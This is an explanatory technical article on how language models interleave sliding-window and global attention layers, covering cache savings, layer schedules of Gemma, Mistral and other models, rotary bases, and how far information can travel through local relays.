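# Interleaved sliding-window and global attention layers, and how information travels long distances through them

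## What are sliding-window and global layers, and how do current models arrange them?

In a language model that interleaves local and global attention, most layers connect each token only to a fixed number of tokens just before it, while a few layers connect it to the whole preceding text. Developers do this to reduce the memory that long texts require. Google's Gemma 2, Gemma 3 and Gemma 4 and Meta's Muse Glimmer, all open-weight models, interleave both kinds of layers. Only the global layers can retrieve a fact from 50,000 tokens back in one step. By any other route, the information has to pass through tokens in between.

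A *local layer*, or sliding-window layer, is an attention layer where each token can attend only to the last W tokens, including itself. The *window* W is 1,024 tokens in Gemma 3, or roughly 750 English words. In a *global layer*, each token can attend to every earlier token. A model's *layer schedule* is the order in which it stacks the two kinds, such as five local layers followed by one global layer, repeated. Software usually counts layers from 0, so the sixth layer is layer 5.

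### The parts of a transformer that matter here

These models are decoder-only transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and give each token position a vector, a list of a few thousand numbers. A stack of layers then updates these vectors in turn. Each layer adds its output to the vector at each position, and this running sum is the *residual stream*. The model uses the residual stream at the last position, after the top layer, to compute a probability for every possible next token.

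A layer has two parts. The feed-forward network transforms each position on its own, and attention moves information between positions. How information travels through a text therefore depends on which positions attention may connect in each layer.

An attention layer consists of several *heads* working in parallel (8 in the smallest Gemma 2 model, 32 in the largest). At every position, each head computes three shorter vectors from the residual stream: a query, a key and a value. The head uses queries and keys to determine where to attend. It scores a query at position q against a key at position k by taking their dot product, and the softmax function turns all the scores for q into positive weights that sum to 1. The head then copies information by averaging the values with those weights and adding a transformed version of the average to the residual stream at q. If 90% of the weight falls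 on one earlier token, the head copies mostly from that token.

Because the model predicts the next token, a position must not use information from later tokens. A *causal mask* enforces this by blocking every key to the right of the query.

Because the mask stops earlier positions from attending to later ones, their keys and values stay the same as the text grows. A model generating text one token at a time can therefore compute them once and store them in a *KV cache* for later queries. In a model with only global layers, each new token adds one key and one value per head (or per group of heads that share them) to the cache in every layer.

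A plain dot product carries no information about how far apart two tokens are. Most current models add this information with *rotary position encodings* (RoPE), which divide each query and key into pairs of numbers and rotate each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. The rotations affect the score only through the difference between the query's and key's angles, which depends on the distance between the tokens. Pairs rotate at different rates, and a constant called the *RoPE base* determines how slowly the slowest pairs rotate.

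### The local mask, exactly

A global layer lets the query at position q attend to any key at position k with k ≤ q. A local layer adds one condition: q − k must be at most W − 1. Written as a number that the software adds to the score before the softmax,

$$M_{qk} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } 0 \le q-k \le W-1 \\ -\infty & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

With W = 4, the query at position 10 can attend to positions 7, 8, 9 and 10. All other positions get a score of minus infinity, which the softmax turns into a weight of zero, so the weights within the window sum to 1. A head in a local layer therefore always attends to something in its window, even if nothing there is useful.

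*You Only Cache Once* (2024), a paper on a memory-saving decoder design, and *Post-Boundary Bridge* (2026), a study of how local layers pass information between global ones, use the same definition with different symbols. Not every author counts the same way. In *Mistral 7B*, Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2023) wrote in a figure caption that a token attends to at most W tokens, but in the main text they gave the range as positions i − W to i, which is W + 1 tokens. Raschka, who explains model architectures on his website, warns that implementations also differ on this point and recommends a test at the boundary. Layer 0 is the cleanest place to test because no earlier layer can have carried a token's content closer to q. Changing the token W positions before q should leave the layer's output at q unchanged, while changing the token W − 1 positions before q can alter it.

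The window slides with the query, so any two tokens fewer than W positions apart can interact. If the text were instead cut into separate blocks of W tokens, neighbouring tokens on either side of a cut could not interact.

If the text is no longer than W tokens, the extra condition excludes nothing, and a local layer can attend to the same keys as a global one. In Gemma 3, the condition starts to exclude keys at the 1,025th token.

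*Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that Gemma 3 treats images differently from text. Text queries use a causal window of 1,024 tokens, including the current position, while tokens within one image block can attend to each other in both directions. The paper also describes T5Gemma 2, which has an encoder that processes the input and a decoder that writes the output. The decoder's local layers limit attention to the last 512 decoder tokens, but every decoder layer, local or not, can also attend to the entire encoded input.

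### What the window saves

Gemma 3 4B has 34 layers, 5 of them global, and supports texts of up to 131,072 tokens. For a text of that length, we can measure each layer's cache in positions, one for each token whose key and value the layer has to keep.

- If all 34 layers were global, the cache would hold 34 × 131,072 = 4,456,448 positions.
- The 5 global layers that the model really has hold 5 × 131,072 = 655,360.
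- Its 29 local layers need only the last 1,024 tokens each, so they hold 29 × 1,024 = 29,696.

The mixed model keeps 685,056 positions, about 15% as many as the all-global model. Its 29 local layers together take less than a quarter of the space of one global layer.

For a model with N layers, G of them global, and a text of n tokens (n at least W), the share is

$$\frac{G}{N} + \frac{N-G}{N}\cdot\frac{W}{n}.$$

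The second term, which covers the sliding-window layers, shrinks as the text grows. Gemma 3 4B needs 36% of the all-global cache at 4,096 tokens and 17% at 32,768, and the share can never fall below 5/34, or 14.7%. On long texts, the number of global layers therefore determines almost the entire cache size, and a smaller window saves very little more. Gemma 2 still needs 75% of the all-global cache at its maximum length of 8,192 tokens, because half its layers are global and its window is 4,096 tokens.

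Google's own measurement is in a different unit. The Gemma Team at Google DeepMind, in the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), compared the cache with the memory that the model's weights occupy, for a 2-billion-parameter model and 32,000 tokens of text. With global layers only, the cache added 60% on top of the weights. With three local layers to each global one and a window of 1,024, it added less than 15%. (That this figure resembles the 15% above is a coincidence.)

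Local layers also save computation. On 131,072 tokens, a global layer scores about 8.6 billion query-key pairs, while a local layer with a window of 1,024 scores about 134 million, about 64 times fewer.

Neither saving is automatic. As Raschka points out, a program can compute every score and then mask most of them, which gives the right output but takes nearly all the computation of full attention. It can also apply the mask but keep the complete cache, so to save memory the software must discard old entries. Jiang and colleagues did this with a rolling buffer, which stores the key and value for position i in slot i mod W. With W = 4,096, the entry for position 5,000 overwrites slot 904. On 32,000 tokens, this made Mistral 7B's cache 8 times smaller. Discarding entries from a model trained with full attention changes its output, so an operator cannot simply switch on a window to save memory.

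### From Longformer to Mistral 7B

An earlier model, *Longformer* (Beltagy, Peters and Cohan, 2020), combined sliding-window and global attention to process documents of thousands of tokens, when comparable models stopped at 512. Each token attended to w/2 tokens on either side, and a few chosen tokens also had global attention: the special token that stands for the whole document in classification, or all the tokens of the question in question answering. These tokens attended to the entire text, and every token in the text attended to them. Gemma instead gives every token global attention, but only in certain layers.

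Beltagy and colleagues named the Sparse Transformer, published in 2019 by Child and colleagues at OpenAI, as the earlier model with the most similar attention pattern. In an early experiment, they also tested the order of layers in a small left-to-right model trained on characters. Windows that grew from 32 at the bottom of the stack to 512 at the top gave an error of 1.21 bits per character, compared with 1.23 for a fixed window of 230 and 1.24 for the reverse order. The gap is small and comes from one short training setup, but the total window width was about the same in all three, so the order alone made some difference.

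EleutherAI's GPT-Neo models of 2021 came closer to the present arrangement, alternating whole global layers with whole local ones. The first version of Mistral 7B (v0.1) has no global layers, though many people believe it alternates them with local ones. All 32 of its layers have the same window of 4,096 tokens. Jiang and colleagues relied on the stack of layers to carry information further than one window, since each layer can pass content on from where the layer below left it. The distance information can travel this way depends on the number of layers and their order.

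The next version, v0.2, dropped the sliding window. The list of changes on the model card, Mistral AI's *mistralai-Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0-2*, includes "No Sliding-Window Attention" and a maximum context length of 32,000 tokens instead of 8,000. A result about local attention in v0.1 therefore does not carry over to v0.2. The configuration file can also be misread. In a Hugging Face discussion, *Sliding window is null in config file*, a user found the window set to "null" for v0.2, while the library's documentation gave 4,096 as the default in that case. The user checked the code and found that null turns the window off.

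### The schedules of released models

Gemma 2 brought back the mixture of local and global attention by alternating the two from layer to layer. In *Gemma 2* (2024), the Gemma Team credits Beltagy and colleagues with the interleaving, although their version mixed the two inside each layer. Gemma 3 uses five local layers for each global one, beginning with a local layer, and its window is a quarter the size of Gemma 2's. Gemma 4 keeps the five-to-one ratio in all its sizes but the smallest. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) gives the ratios, and Google DeepMind's model card, *Gemma 4 31B*, gives the window sizes and layer counts.

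*Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) describes Meta's model for personal computers, which has a larger window and more global layers than Gemma 3. *ZGCM-1* (2026) describes an open model built for mathematics and web search, which has the same ratio of sliding-window to global layers as Gemma 3 but a window of only 128 tokens, about one paragraph.

| Model | Layers | Window (tokens) | Local : global | Global layers |
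|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 32 | 4,096 | all local | 0 |
| Gemma 2 2B / 9B / 27B | 26 / 42 / 46 | 4,096 | 1 : 1 | 13 / 21 / 23 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 1,024 | 5 : 1 | 5 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 35 | 512 | 4 : 1 | 7 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 42 | 512 | 5 : 1 | 7 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 48 | 1,024 | 5 : 1 | 8 |
| Gemma 4 26B A4B | 30 | 1,024 | 5 : 1 | 5 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 60 | 1,024 | 5 : 1 | 10 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 52 | 2,048 | 3 : 1 | 13 |
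| ZGCM-1 | 32 | 128 | 5 : 1 | 5 |

The schedule in the Muse Glimmer row is uncertain because Meta's document gives two different ones. The text describes three local layers followed by one global layer, but the architecture table shows two local layers followed by one global layer. The model's 52 layers divide evenly into groups of four but not groups of three, which favours the text. This is weak evidence, though, because Gemma 3 4B's 34 layers don't divide evenly into its six-layer pattern either. The difference matters because, at 131,072 tokens, the three-to-one schedule needs 26% of the cache of an all-global model and the two-to-one schedule needs 34%. Anyone planning an experiment on the model should take the schedule from the released configuration.

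The ratio of local to global layers also doesn't specify where the global layers sit or how many local layers follow the last one. In Gemma 3 4B, layers 5, 11, 17, 23 and 29 are global, so the top four layers, 30 to 33, are all local. ZGCM-1 has global layers in the same five positions, with two local layers on top. In Gemma 4, the final layer is always global, according to Google DeepMind's model card. The layer counts are consistent with this, since each is a multiple of the repeating block's length. Raschka's *Gemma 4 Architecture and Benchmark Notes* confirms from the 31B model's configuration that a block of five local layers and then one global layer repeats through the whole stack.

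Layer numbering is inconsistent, and an experimenter who is off by one will mistake a local layer for a global one. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* lists the global layers of Gemma 3 4B as 6, 12, 18, 24 and 30, where layer 0 means the input before any layer has acted. The developers of ZGCM-1 count from 1 in their text and from 0 in a figure caption a few lines away.

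In the two smallest Gemma 4 models, some layers reuse keys and values cached by other layers. This applies to 20 of the 35 layers in E2B and 18 of the 42 in E4B, so the simple count used for Gemma 3 would overstate their cache memory.

### Two rotary bases in one model

Local and global layers in Gemma 3 differ in their RoPE base as well as their mask. The local layers use a base of 10,000, the value Gemma 2 used, and the global layers use 1,000,000.

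The reason is that the slowest of the rotating pairs turns by roughly 1/base radians per token. With a base of 10,000, it turns by about a tenth of a radian (6 degrees) across a 1,024-token window, so each distance in the window has its own angle. Over 131,072 tokens the same pair would go round more than twice, and very different distances would produce the same angle. A base of 1,000,000 reduces the turn over that distance to about 0.13 radians. The Gemma Team trained the 4B, 12B and 27B models mostly on 32,000-token texts, with longer ones only at the end, and also rescaled the rotation by a factor of 8 for the longer texts.

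Mistral AI made a similar change in Mistral 7B, which does not mix sliding-window and global layers. Version 0.2 removed the sliding window, increased the maximum context length, and raised the RoPE base to 1,000,000.

Gemma 4 keeps both of Gemma 3's RoPE bases but changes the global layers again. They use p-RoPE, which rotates only a fraction p of each query and key, here a quarter, and leaves the rest without position information. Except in E2B and E4B, the global layers also reuse their keys as values. The Gemma Team reports that this shrinks the global cache by 37.5%, which matches a simple count. A layer normally stores a key and a value of equal length. If the two differ only in the rotated quarter, it needs to store one vector and a quarter of another, or 1.25 units instead of 2.

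Meta's Muse Glimmer uses rotary encoding, with a base of 500,000, only in its local layers. The global layers depend on position information that earlier local layers have added to the residual stream. A head in a global layer can match a query to a key 100,000 tokens back by content, but its attention score has no term for the distance between them.

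## How far can information travel through a given order of layers?

A model can use a distant token only if a chain of attention steps connects that token to the position where the model predicts the next token. Whether such a chain exists depends only on the window size and the layer schedule, so you can work it out from the model's configuration alone.

The calculation treats the model as a grid of points, where (i, l) is the residual stream at position i as it enters layer l, and (i, 0) is the initial vector for token i. An arrow runs from (k, l) to (q, l + 1) if the mask of layer l lets a query at q attend to the key at k. Another arrow always runs from (q, l) to (q, l + 1), because the residual stream carries each position's vector to the next layer. The feed-forward network adds no arrows between positions, and no arrow points to an earlier position. In a model with N layers, the token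 at position s can affect the prediction at position q only if a path of arrows leads from (s, 0) to (q, N).

### The reach of local layers

In a local layer, an arrow spans at most W − 1 positions. DeLise and Cromelin (2026), in *Thinking Outside the Box*, a study of models that keep only a fixed number of recent cache entries, build the reach up from this fact one layer at a time. Let R_l be the greatest distance from which a token's state can depend on an earlier token after l layers. Before any attention, the state depends only on its own token, and each layer then adds W − 1:

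$$R_0 = 0, \qquad R_{l+1} = R_l + (W-1), \qquad \text{so } R_L = L(W-1).$$

With W = 4, one layer lets the state at position 10 depend on positions 7 to 10. After that layer, the state at position 7 can depend on positions 4 to 7, so a second layer lets position 10 depend on position 4, which is 2 × 3 = 6 positions back.

*LT2* (2026), a paper on transformers that run the same layer repeatedly, proves by induction that the reachable positions have no gaps, so every token within the reach has a path, not only those at multiples of W − 1. The proof depends only on the layer's mask, so it also covers a stack of different layers with the same window.

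The first version of Mistral 7B has 32 local layers and a window of 4,096, so its reach is 32 × 4,095 = 131,040 positions. *Sliding-window beats linear attention* (2026) approximates the reach as the number of layers times the window, which gives 131,072. The difference of 32 tokens, one per layer, matters little. The larger figure would be exact in software where each query attends to 4,096 earlier tokens as well as itself.

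Only one path covers the full 131,040 positions, and it requires every layer to attend to the oldest token in its window. Mistral 7B never needed that path because its first version took texts of up to 8,000 tokens, which two local steps can cross. DeLise and Cromelin stress that the formula gives the distance over which a dependence is possible, and that a model may still pass on nothing useful over that distance.

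Deleting old cache entries doesn't shorten the reach, as long as the software keeps the remaining entries unchanged. If position k attended to an older token while that token was still in the window, the key and value at k can still carry the token's content after its own entry is gone. If the software instead cuts the text to its last W tokens and recomputes all their states, earlier tokens can have no effect, and the reach falls to W − 1 however many layers the model has.

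In a global layer, every position can attend to all earlier positions. A single global layer anywhere in the stack therefore removes the limit on distance, because information can stay at the source position until that layer, cross the whole distance in one step, and then stay at the answer position. *LT2* describes PowerAttention, a design between sliding-window and global attention in which some heads attend to the tokens 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on positions back, in addition to the usual window. Its reach grows exponentially with the number of layers, while that of a plain window grows linearly.

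### Three routes through Gemma 3 4B

The Gemma documentation's *gm.nn.Gemma3_4B* page lists the layers of Gemma 3 4B in order. Layers 5, 11, 17, 23 and 29 are global, and the other 29 are local. Information can travel at most 1,023 positions in each local layer. Suppose the answer depends on a token 20,000 positions before the end of the text.

The shortest route is a *direct read*, in which the content stays at the source until one of the five global layers, where a head at the answer position attends to it.

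Information can also take local steps on both sides of a global read. Local layers first copy the content forward from the source to another token, such as the full stop at the end of the sentence. A global head copies it from there to a token nearer the answer, and later local layers bring it the rest of the way. On this route no head attends from the answer position to the source, so a plot of the attention weights would show no link between the two. The room for local steps depends on which global layer does the reading:

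| Global layer | Local layers before it | Farthest move before the read | Local layers after it | Farthest move after the read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5,115 | 24 | 24,552 |
| 11 | 10 | 10,230 | 19 | 19,437 |
| 17 | 15 | 15,345 | 14 | 14,322 |
| 23 | 20 | 20,460 | 9 | 9,207 |
| 29 | 25 | 25,575 | 4 | 4,092 |

The remaining route is a *relay* through local layers alone. Covering 20,000 positions this way takes at least 20 local layers, since 19 reach only 19,437 positions and 20 reach 20,460. Gemma 3 4B has 29 local layers, which is enough. Each step has to span 1,000 positions on average, nearly the whole window, if only 20 of them take part, and about 690 if all 29 do. Together, the local layers can carry information at most 29,667 positions, and anything farther away has to pass through a global layer. In ZGCM-1, the open model with a 128-token window, the limit is 3,429 positions.

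In Gemma 3 4B, a relay over 20,000 positions needs twenty local layers. The twentieth is layer 22, so the relay cannot finish earlier. Information about the source that reaches the answer position before layer 22 has run must have come through a global layer. Information found there later could have come by any of the routes, and an experimenter would need to switch off the global reads to tell the routes apart. The next section covers how much information survives a long relay.

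### How many lookups one pass allows

Some questions require several facts that have to be found in order, because each fact determines which one to look for next. For example, a long text might state, in widely separated places, that a key is in the blue house, that the blue house belongs to Ines, and that Ines lives in Porto. To answer "In which city is the key?", a head at the answer position first has to retrieve "blue house". A later head can query for the owner of the blue house only after that, and another can query for where Ines lives only after the second has found her name.

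The heads in one layer all compute their queries from the same residual stream, so they can do many lookups at once, but none can use what another finds. A lookup that depends on another's result therefore needs a later layer, and that layer has to be global if the lookup reaches back more than 1,023 positions in one step. Gemma 3 4B has five global layers, so one forward pass (a single run of the text through all the layers) allows at most five of these long-range lookups in which each depends on the one before. Three would be enough to answer the question about the key.

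The limit applies to the length of the chain of lookups, not to the number of facts. If the text mentions Porto first and the blue house later, the tokens that name Ines as the owner can fetch "Porto" before the question appears, so the answer position has one lookup fewer to make. Tokens elsewhere in the text can combine other pairs of facts in the same layer. Five layers may therefore be enough for a question that needs six facts, depending on the order in which the text gives them.

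The limit also applies to each forward pass separately. When a model writes an intermediate result into its output, later passes can start from that result at layer 0. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* describes a thinking mode in which the model writes out a reasoning trace before its response. If a model writes "the blue house belongs to Ines" in such a trace, it can use all its global layers again for the next step.

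### Why the order of the layers matters

A global layer can fetch only what earlier layers have already computed at the source position. For example, two small stacks might each have five local layers and one global layer. Both reach the entire text and need the same cache, but the global layer is at the bottom of one and at the top of the other.

Suppose a distant passage reads "Maria was born in Lisbon" and the text ends with a question about where Maria was born. If the global layer is at the bottom, the state at "Lisbon" is the plain vector for that word, and the query at the end of the text comes from the last token alone. Neither contains anything about Maria, so a head in this layer has no basis for picking out "Lisbon". If the global layer is at the top, the five local layers can first add information about "Maria" and "born" to the state at "Lisbon" and build a suitable query at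 the end of the text. A global head can then match the two, but the model has only one feed-forward network left to process what it has fetched.

Models that repeat the pattern can fetch distant information at several depths. In Gemma 3 4B, global layer 5 can fetch what layers 0 to 4 have computed at the source, which can depend only on the source token and the 5,115 tokens before it. If layer 12 computes something at the source, the first global layer that can fetch it is layer 17, and layers 23 and 29 can too.

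The last global layer in Gemma 3 4B is layer 29, and only four local layers follow it. Information that layer 29 first writes at a source token can therefore travel at most 4,092 positions. The limit is 3,069 positions for information that layer 30 first writes, and it falls by 1,023 with each later layer, reaching zero at layer 33. The four local layers can process information the model has already fetched and pass it between nearby tokens, but they cannot bring in a new result from 20,000 tokens back.

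*A Visual Guide to Gemma 4*, by Grootendorst, notes that Gemma 4 changed this by always making the last layer global. Gemma 4 26B A4B has global layers at the same five positions, 5, 11, 17, 23 and 29, but ends at layer 29. Both models therefore allow the same number of dependent far lookups. In the Gemma 4 model, the last layer can read, at any distance, everything that layers 0 to 28 write at a source. The advantage of the Gemma 3 model is that what layer 29 fetches passes through five feed-forward networks instead of one.

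The public release doesn't include enough information to determine how much the change matters. Raschka notes that Google published no ablation separating the effects of architecture, data and training on Gemma 4's higher scores.

### Layers that reuse earlier keys and values

In the designs discussed so far, every layer computes its keys and values from the residual stream entering that layer. Gemma 3n, the family Google released in 2025 for phones and other small devices, works differently, as do the two smallest Gemma 4 models. Sanseviero and Ballantyne (2025) explain in *Introducing Gemma 3n*, Google's developer guide, that the top layers take their keys and values directly from the middle of the stack.

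According to Hugging Face's *Gemma3n* page, each local layer in the reusing range takes the keys and values of the last local layer before the range, and each global layer takes those of the last global layer before it. Raschka describes the same rule for Gemma 4 and adds that the reusing layers still compute their own queries. Reusing layers of the same type can therefore attend to different tokens, but they read the same values from any given token.

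The sources agree on how many layers do this. For Gemma 3n, the Gemma documentation's *gm.nn.Gemma3n_E4B* page gives the reusing share as three sevenths of 35 layers, or 15, which matches Hugging Face's figure. The Gemma documentation's *gm.nn.Gemma3n_E2B* page gives a third of 30 layers, or 10. For Gemma 4 E4B, the configuration file that Google published confirms the 18 layers in the *Gemma 4 Technical Report*. Together with the layer schedules, these counts determine which layers supply the keys and values:

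| Model | Layers | Reusing layers | Local layer that supplies keys and values | Global layer that supplies keys and values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3n E2B | 30 | 10 (layers 20–29) | 18 | 19 |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 35 | 15 (layers 20–34) | 18 | 19 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 35 | 20 (layers 15–34) | 13 | 14 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 42 | 18 (layers 24–41) | 22 | 23 |

Developers reuse keys and values to save memory and time. On long texts, where the global layers take up most of the cache, Gemma 4 E4B saves about 43% by storing keys and values for four global layers instead of seven. E2B stores them for three instead of seven and saves about 57%. Raschka's larger estimate for E4B, about 6 gigabytes saved at 128,000 tokens, ignores the sliding window and counts every layer as if it stored the whole text. Reuse reduces the model's capacity somewhat, because the upper layers no longer have their own keys and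 values. Raschka cites research on small models in which the loss was minimal.

Reusing keys and values across layers also limits how deep in the model a change to a source token can still affect the answer. In Gemma 4 E4B, global layers 29, 35 and 41 all use the keys and values that layer 23 computed. Other tokens therefore never attend to what layers 23 to 41 add to the residual stream at a source token, and those additions can affect only the prediction at that token's own position. Changing a distant source token's state at the input to layer 23 may still alter the answer, but changing it at the input to layer 24 cannot, whatever the model has learned. In Gemma 4 E2B, such a change can matter no later than the input to layer 14, and more than half of the layers come after that point. Gemma 4 31B does not reuse keys and values across layers, so a change to the source can still matter at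 the input to its final layer, 59.

*You Only Cache Once* describes a similar design from 2024 that takes advantage of this cut-off. The lower half of the stack processes the text with a form of attention that needs less computation, such as a sliding window. Every layer in the upper half then reads one shared set of keys and values computed from the lower half's output. While the model is taking in a prompt, the software can stop halfway up the stack for all tokens but the last, "without changing the final output", because the upper layers' states at those tokens don't influence later positions. For a prompt of 512,000 tokens, this step took less than 6 seconds instead of 180, partly because the lower half's attention needs much less computation than full attention. Sanseviero and Ballantyne report that Gemma 3n takes in prompts twice as fast as Gemma 3 4B, but that comparison doesn't isolate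 the effect of reuse either, since the two models also differ in window size and in other parts of their architecture.

Reusing keys and values also shortens the distance information can travel by relay. Gemma 4 E4B has 35 local layers with a window of 512, but 15 of them read the keys and values of layer 22. A token that picks something up in layer 24 can't pass it to another token in layer 25, because the keys and values that layer 25 reads were computed in layer 22. Layer 22 and the 15 layers that reuse its keys and values therefore count as a single step, so the local reach is 20 × 511 = 10,220 positions, rather than the 35 × 511 = 17,885 that the formula gives. For the same reason, content that a token fetches from far away in layer 23 stays at that token, and no local layer can spread it to neighbouring tokens.

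Chains of lookups from the answer position still work, because each layer forms new queries from what that position has found so far. E4B's seven global layers allow seven long-distance lookups in a row, the last four of which read the same stored keys and values. The question about the key and the blue house is not a problem if the three facts are in the text and the answer position combines them. But if the sentence about the house needs to pick up "Porto" in advance, it has to do so before layer 23, because anything it gathers later never enters the keys and values that other tokens read.

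## How much information survives being passed from window to window?

Relaying information across 20,000 positions in Gemma 3 4B takes at least 20 local layers. In each layer, an attention head has to pick that information out of up to 1,024 positions and write it into a vector that already holds other information. If some of the relayed information is lost at every step, nothing usable may arrive.

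Researchers therefore distinguish the reach from the *effective receptive field*, the distance within which earlier tokens appreciably influence the output. *Dissecting Transformer Length Extrapolation via the Lens of Receptive Field Analysis* (2022), a study of how models cope with texts longer than those they were trained on, defines it similarly as the size of the input region "that contributes the most to model outputs".

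### The argument that relays fade

In a 2025 essay, Guangxuan Xiao argued that stacking local layers extends a model's useful range very little. *Why Stacking Sliding Windows Can't See Very Far*, the page on the essay from his research group, MIT HAN Lab, gives an effective receptive field on the order of one window, whatever the depth. The blog post *what i've been reading* (2025) works through the derivation, and an appendix to *LT2* has a formal version.

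The derivation assumes that every head spreads its attention evenly, so each of the W positions in the window gets a weight of 1/W. It starts with a model that has no residual stream. With W = 4 and two layers, information reaches the last position in two steps of 0 to 3 positions each, which makes 16 equally weighted routes. Four of these routes cover 3 positions in total, so the token three positions back has a quarter of the total influence. Only one route (3 + 3) connects to the farthest token, six positions back, so that token has a sixteenth.

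With many layers, the total distance is a sum of many independent steps, so its distribution approaches a bell curve. Each step has a standard deviation of about 0.29W, and the standard deviation of the sum grows with the square root of the number of steps, so after L layers it is about 0.29W√L. *LT2* gives the effective receptive field as twice that, 0.58W√L. For the first version of Mistral 7B, this is about 13,400 tokens, a tenth of the reach.

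But 0.58W√L measures only the width of the bell curve. The curve's centre lies L(W − 1)/2 positions back, as *LT2*'s own formula shows, because attention steps only go backwards, by (W − 1)/2 positions on average. For Mistral 7B, the centre is 65,520 positions back. Without a residual stream, the model would get about two thirds of its information from tokens within 6,700 positions of that point and almost none from the latest sentence. The square-root estimate suits image networks, whose effective receptive fields Luo and colleagues analysed in 2016, because the filters extend equally in all directions and the curve stays centred on the output. It is of little use for language models, which all have a residual stream anyway.

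The second half of the derivation adds the residual stream. It treats each layer as a mixture that keeps a share α of what a position already holds and takes the rest from the window:

$$h^{(l+1)} = \alpha\, h^{(l)} + (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{Attn}\!\left(h^{(l)}\right).$$

To arrive from d positions back, information has to take at least ⌈d/W⌉ attention steps (d/W rounded up), and each step multiplies its weight by 1 − α. If P(d) is the influence of the token d positions back and C is a constant, then

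$$P(d) \le C\,(1-\alpha)^{\lceil d/W \rceil}.$$

α is usually assumed to be between 0.9 and 0.99. With α = 0.95 and C = 1, the bound is 5% for tokens up to one window back, 0.25% for the next window and 0.0125% for the one after that. *LT2* smooths these steps into a continuous curve and finds that it falls to 1% at about 1.5 windows, or roughly 1,570 tokens in Gemma 3. With α = 0.9, it falls to 1% at 2 windows. The formula does not include the number of layers, so on this account adding more would not help.

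*Stacking SWA Notes*, another reader's summary of the essay, lists a wider window, a smaller α, or a non-local route such as a global layer as ways around the limit. *what i've been reading* concludes that models need to alternate local and full-attention layers.

### Counting the routes

The bound follows a single route, but a deep model has many. Information that needs three attention steps can take them in any three layers and stay in the residual stream in the others. In a model with 32 local layers, there are 4,960 ways to choose the three. With α = 0.95, each route has a weight of 0.05³ × 0.95²⁹, or about 0.003%, and together they carry 14% of the total.

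| Attention steps | Routes through 32 layers | Share of total weight (α = 0.95) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 19.4% |
| 1 | 32 | 32.6% |
| 2 | 496 | 26.6% |
| 3 | 4,960 | 14.0% |
| 4 | 35,960 | 5.3% |
| 5 or more | about 4.3 billion | 2.0% |

Steps can be shorter than a full window, so three steps cover about one and a half windows on average. Summing over all routes and step lengths, under the same assumptions as the derivation, gives the influence at each distance. About 17% of the total influence comes from tokens more than 1.5 windows back, the horizon given by the formula. This includes about 7% from beyond two windows and 0.8% from beyond three.

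C therefore depends on depth. For tokens between two and three windows back, the bound is 0.0125% times C, while the exact sum is 5.8% with 32 layers and 30% with 100. C must therefore be at least about 470 with 32 layers and 2,400 with 100. The average distance that information travels is L(1 − α)(W − 1)/2, which is proportional to the number of layers. With α = 0.95, each layer adds a fortieth of a window, which gives 0.8 windows at 32 layers and 2.5 at 100.

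This correction restores a usable signal only over distances of a few windows. Near the maximum reach, hardly any routes remain, and the signal fades as severely as Xiao's argument implies. *what i've been reading* gives the example of 100,000 tokens and a window of 1,000, which takes 100 steps. (The post mentions 10 layers, but 10 layers reach only 10,000 tokens.) In a model of 100 layers, the one route that makes a step in every layer has a weight of 0.05¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁻¹³⁰. For the 20,000-token relay in Gemma 3 4B, at least 20 of the 29 local layers have to take part, and the combined weight of all such routes is less than 10⁻¹⁹. If these assumptions held for real models, the relay would carry almost no information.

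The result also depends heavily on α. At α = 0.99, tokens more than one window back would contribute only about 2% of the weight in a 32-layer model. *LT2* calls values from 0.9 to 0.99 typical of trained models but reports no measurements.

### Do trained heads average evenly?

The assumption that matters most is that heads average evenly over the tokens in their window, and trained heads often violate it. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about images, traced how a reference to one object in the picture travels through the text of the prompt. At a colon near the end of the prompt, 16 attention heads collect this reference, mostly from a single earlier token that names a shape. Blocking these heads from attending to the text left the model's answer unchanged in only 7.8% of cases, compared with 99.8% for blocking the same number of random heads in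 the same layers.

The product of attention weights shrinks much more slowly when attention is sharp. If a head puts 90% of its attention on the right token at each step, the product after 20 steps is still 12%. A head that spreads its attention evenly over a 1,024-token window would put only 0.1% on that token in a single step.

The single number α is a doubtful measure too. A transformer layer does not shrink the residual stream before adding to it. Even if the relayed content is a small part of a vector with thousands of numbers, it may lie in a direction that little else uses. The next head can then read that direction and write the content at full strength into another token, as a repeater restores the signal on a telephone line. Whether a relay fades depends on whether training has produced heads that do this, which we can't tell from the derivation.

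*Block-Recurrent Transformers* (2022), which describes a model that passes a recurrent state from one block of text to the next, gives a reason to expect that training often fails to teach models to relay information across windows. Using context from beyond one window takes several hops, which is harder for models to learn. A token in between has to copy information it has no use for, and the copying helps only if a later head already uses the result. How the training text is split also matters. In Transformer-XL, an older design that works through a text in segments, the first hop goes to stored states from the previous segment, and training cannot adjust how the model computed those states. If the training segments are much longer than the window, training can adjust every step of the chain.

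Dong, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Context Window of Large Language Models via Decomposed Positional Vectors*, measured one signal that crosses windows. They continued training TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, with local attention in every layer, a window of 512 and no position encoding. They then averaged the internal states at each position over 32,000 text samples, which cancels most of what is specific to each text and leaves a vector that depends on the position. Positions too far along for the beginning of the text to influence them all have the same vector. They compared every other position's vector with this one and counted the position as distinct if the cosine similarity was below 0.99.

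After the first layer, only the first few tokens were distinct. Each further layer added about 512 distinct positions, a full window. The signal from the beginning of the text therefore moved as fast as the mask allows, which is faster than would be expected if attention averaged evenly over the window.

This signal is easy to pass on, though, because it is the same in every text, whereas a relay that answers a question has to carry a particular name or number. The test can also detect a slight trace. Dong and colleagues showed that a dependence on the start of the text passes through successive windows, which is a much weaker result than showing that a fact does.

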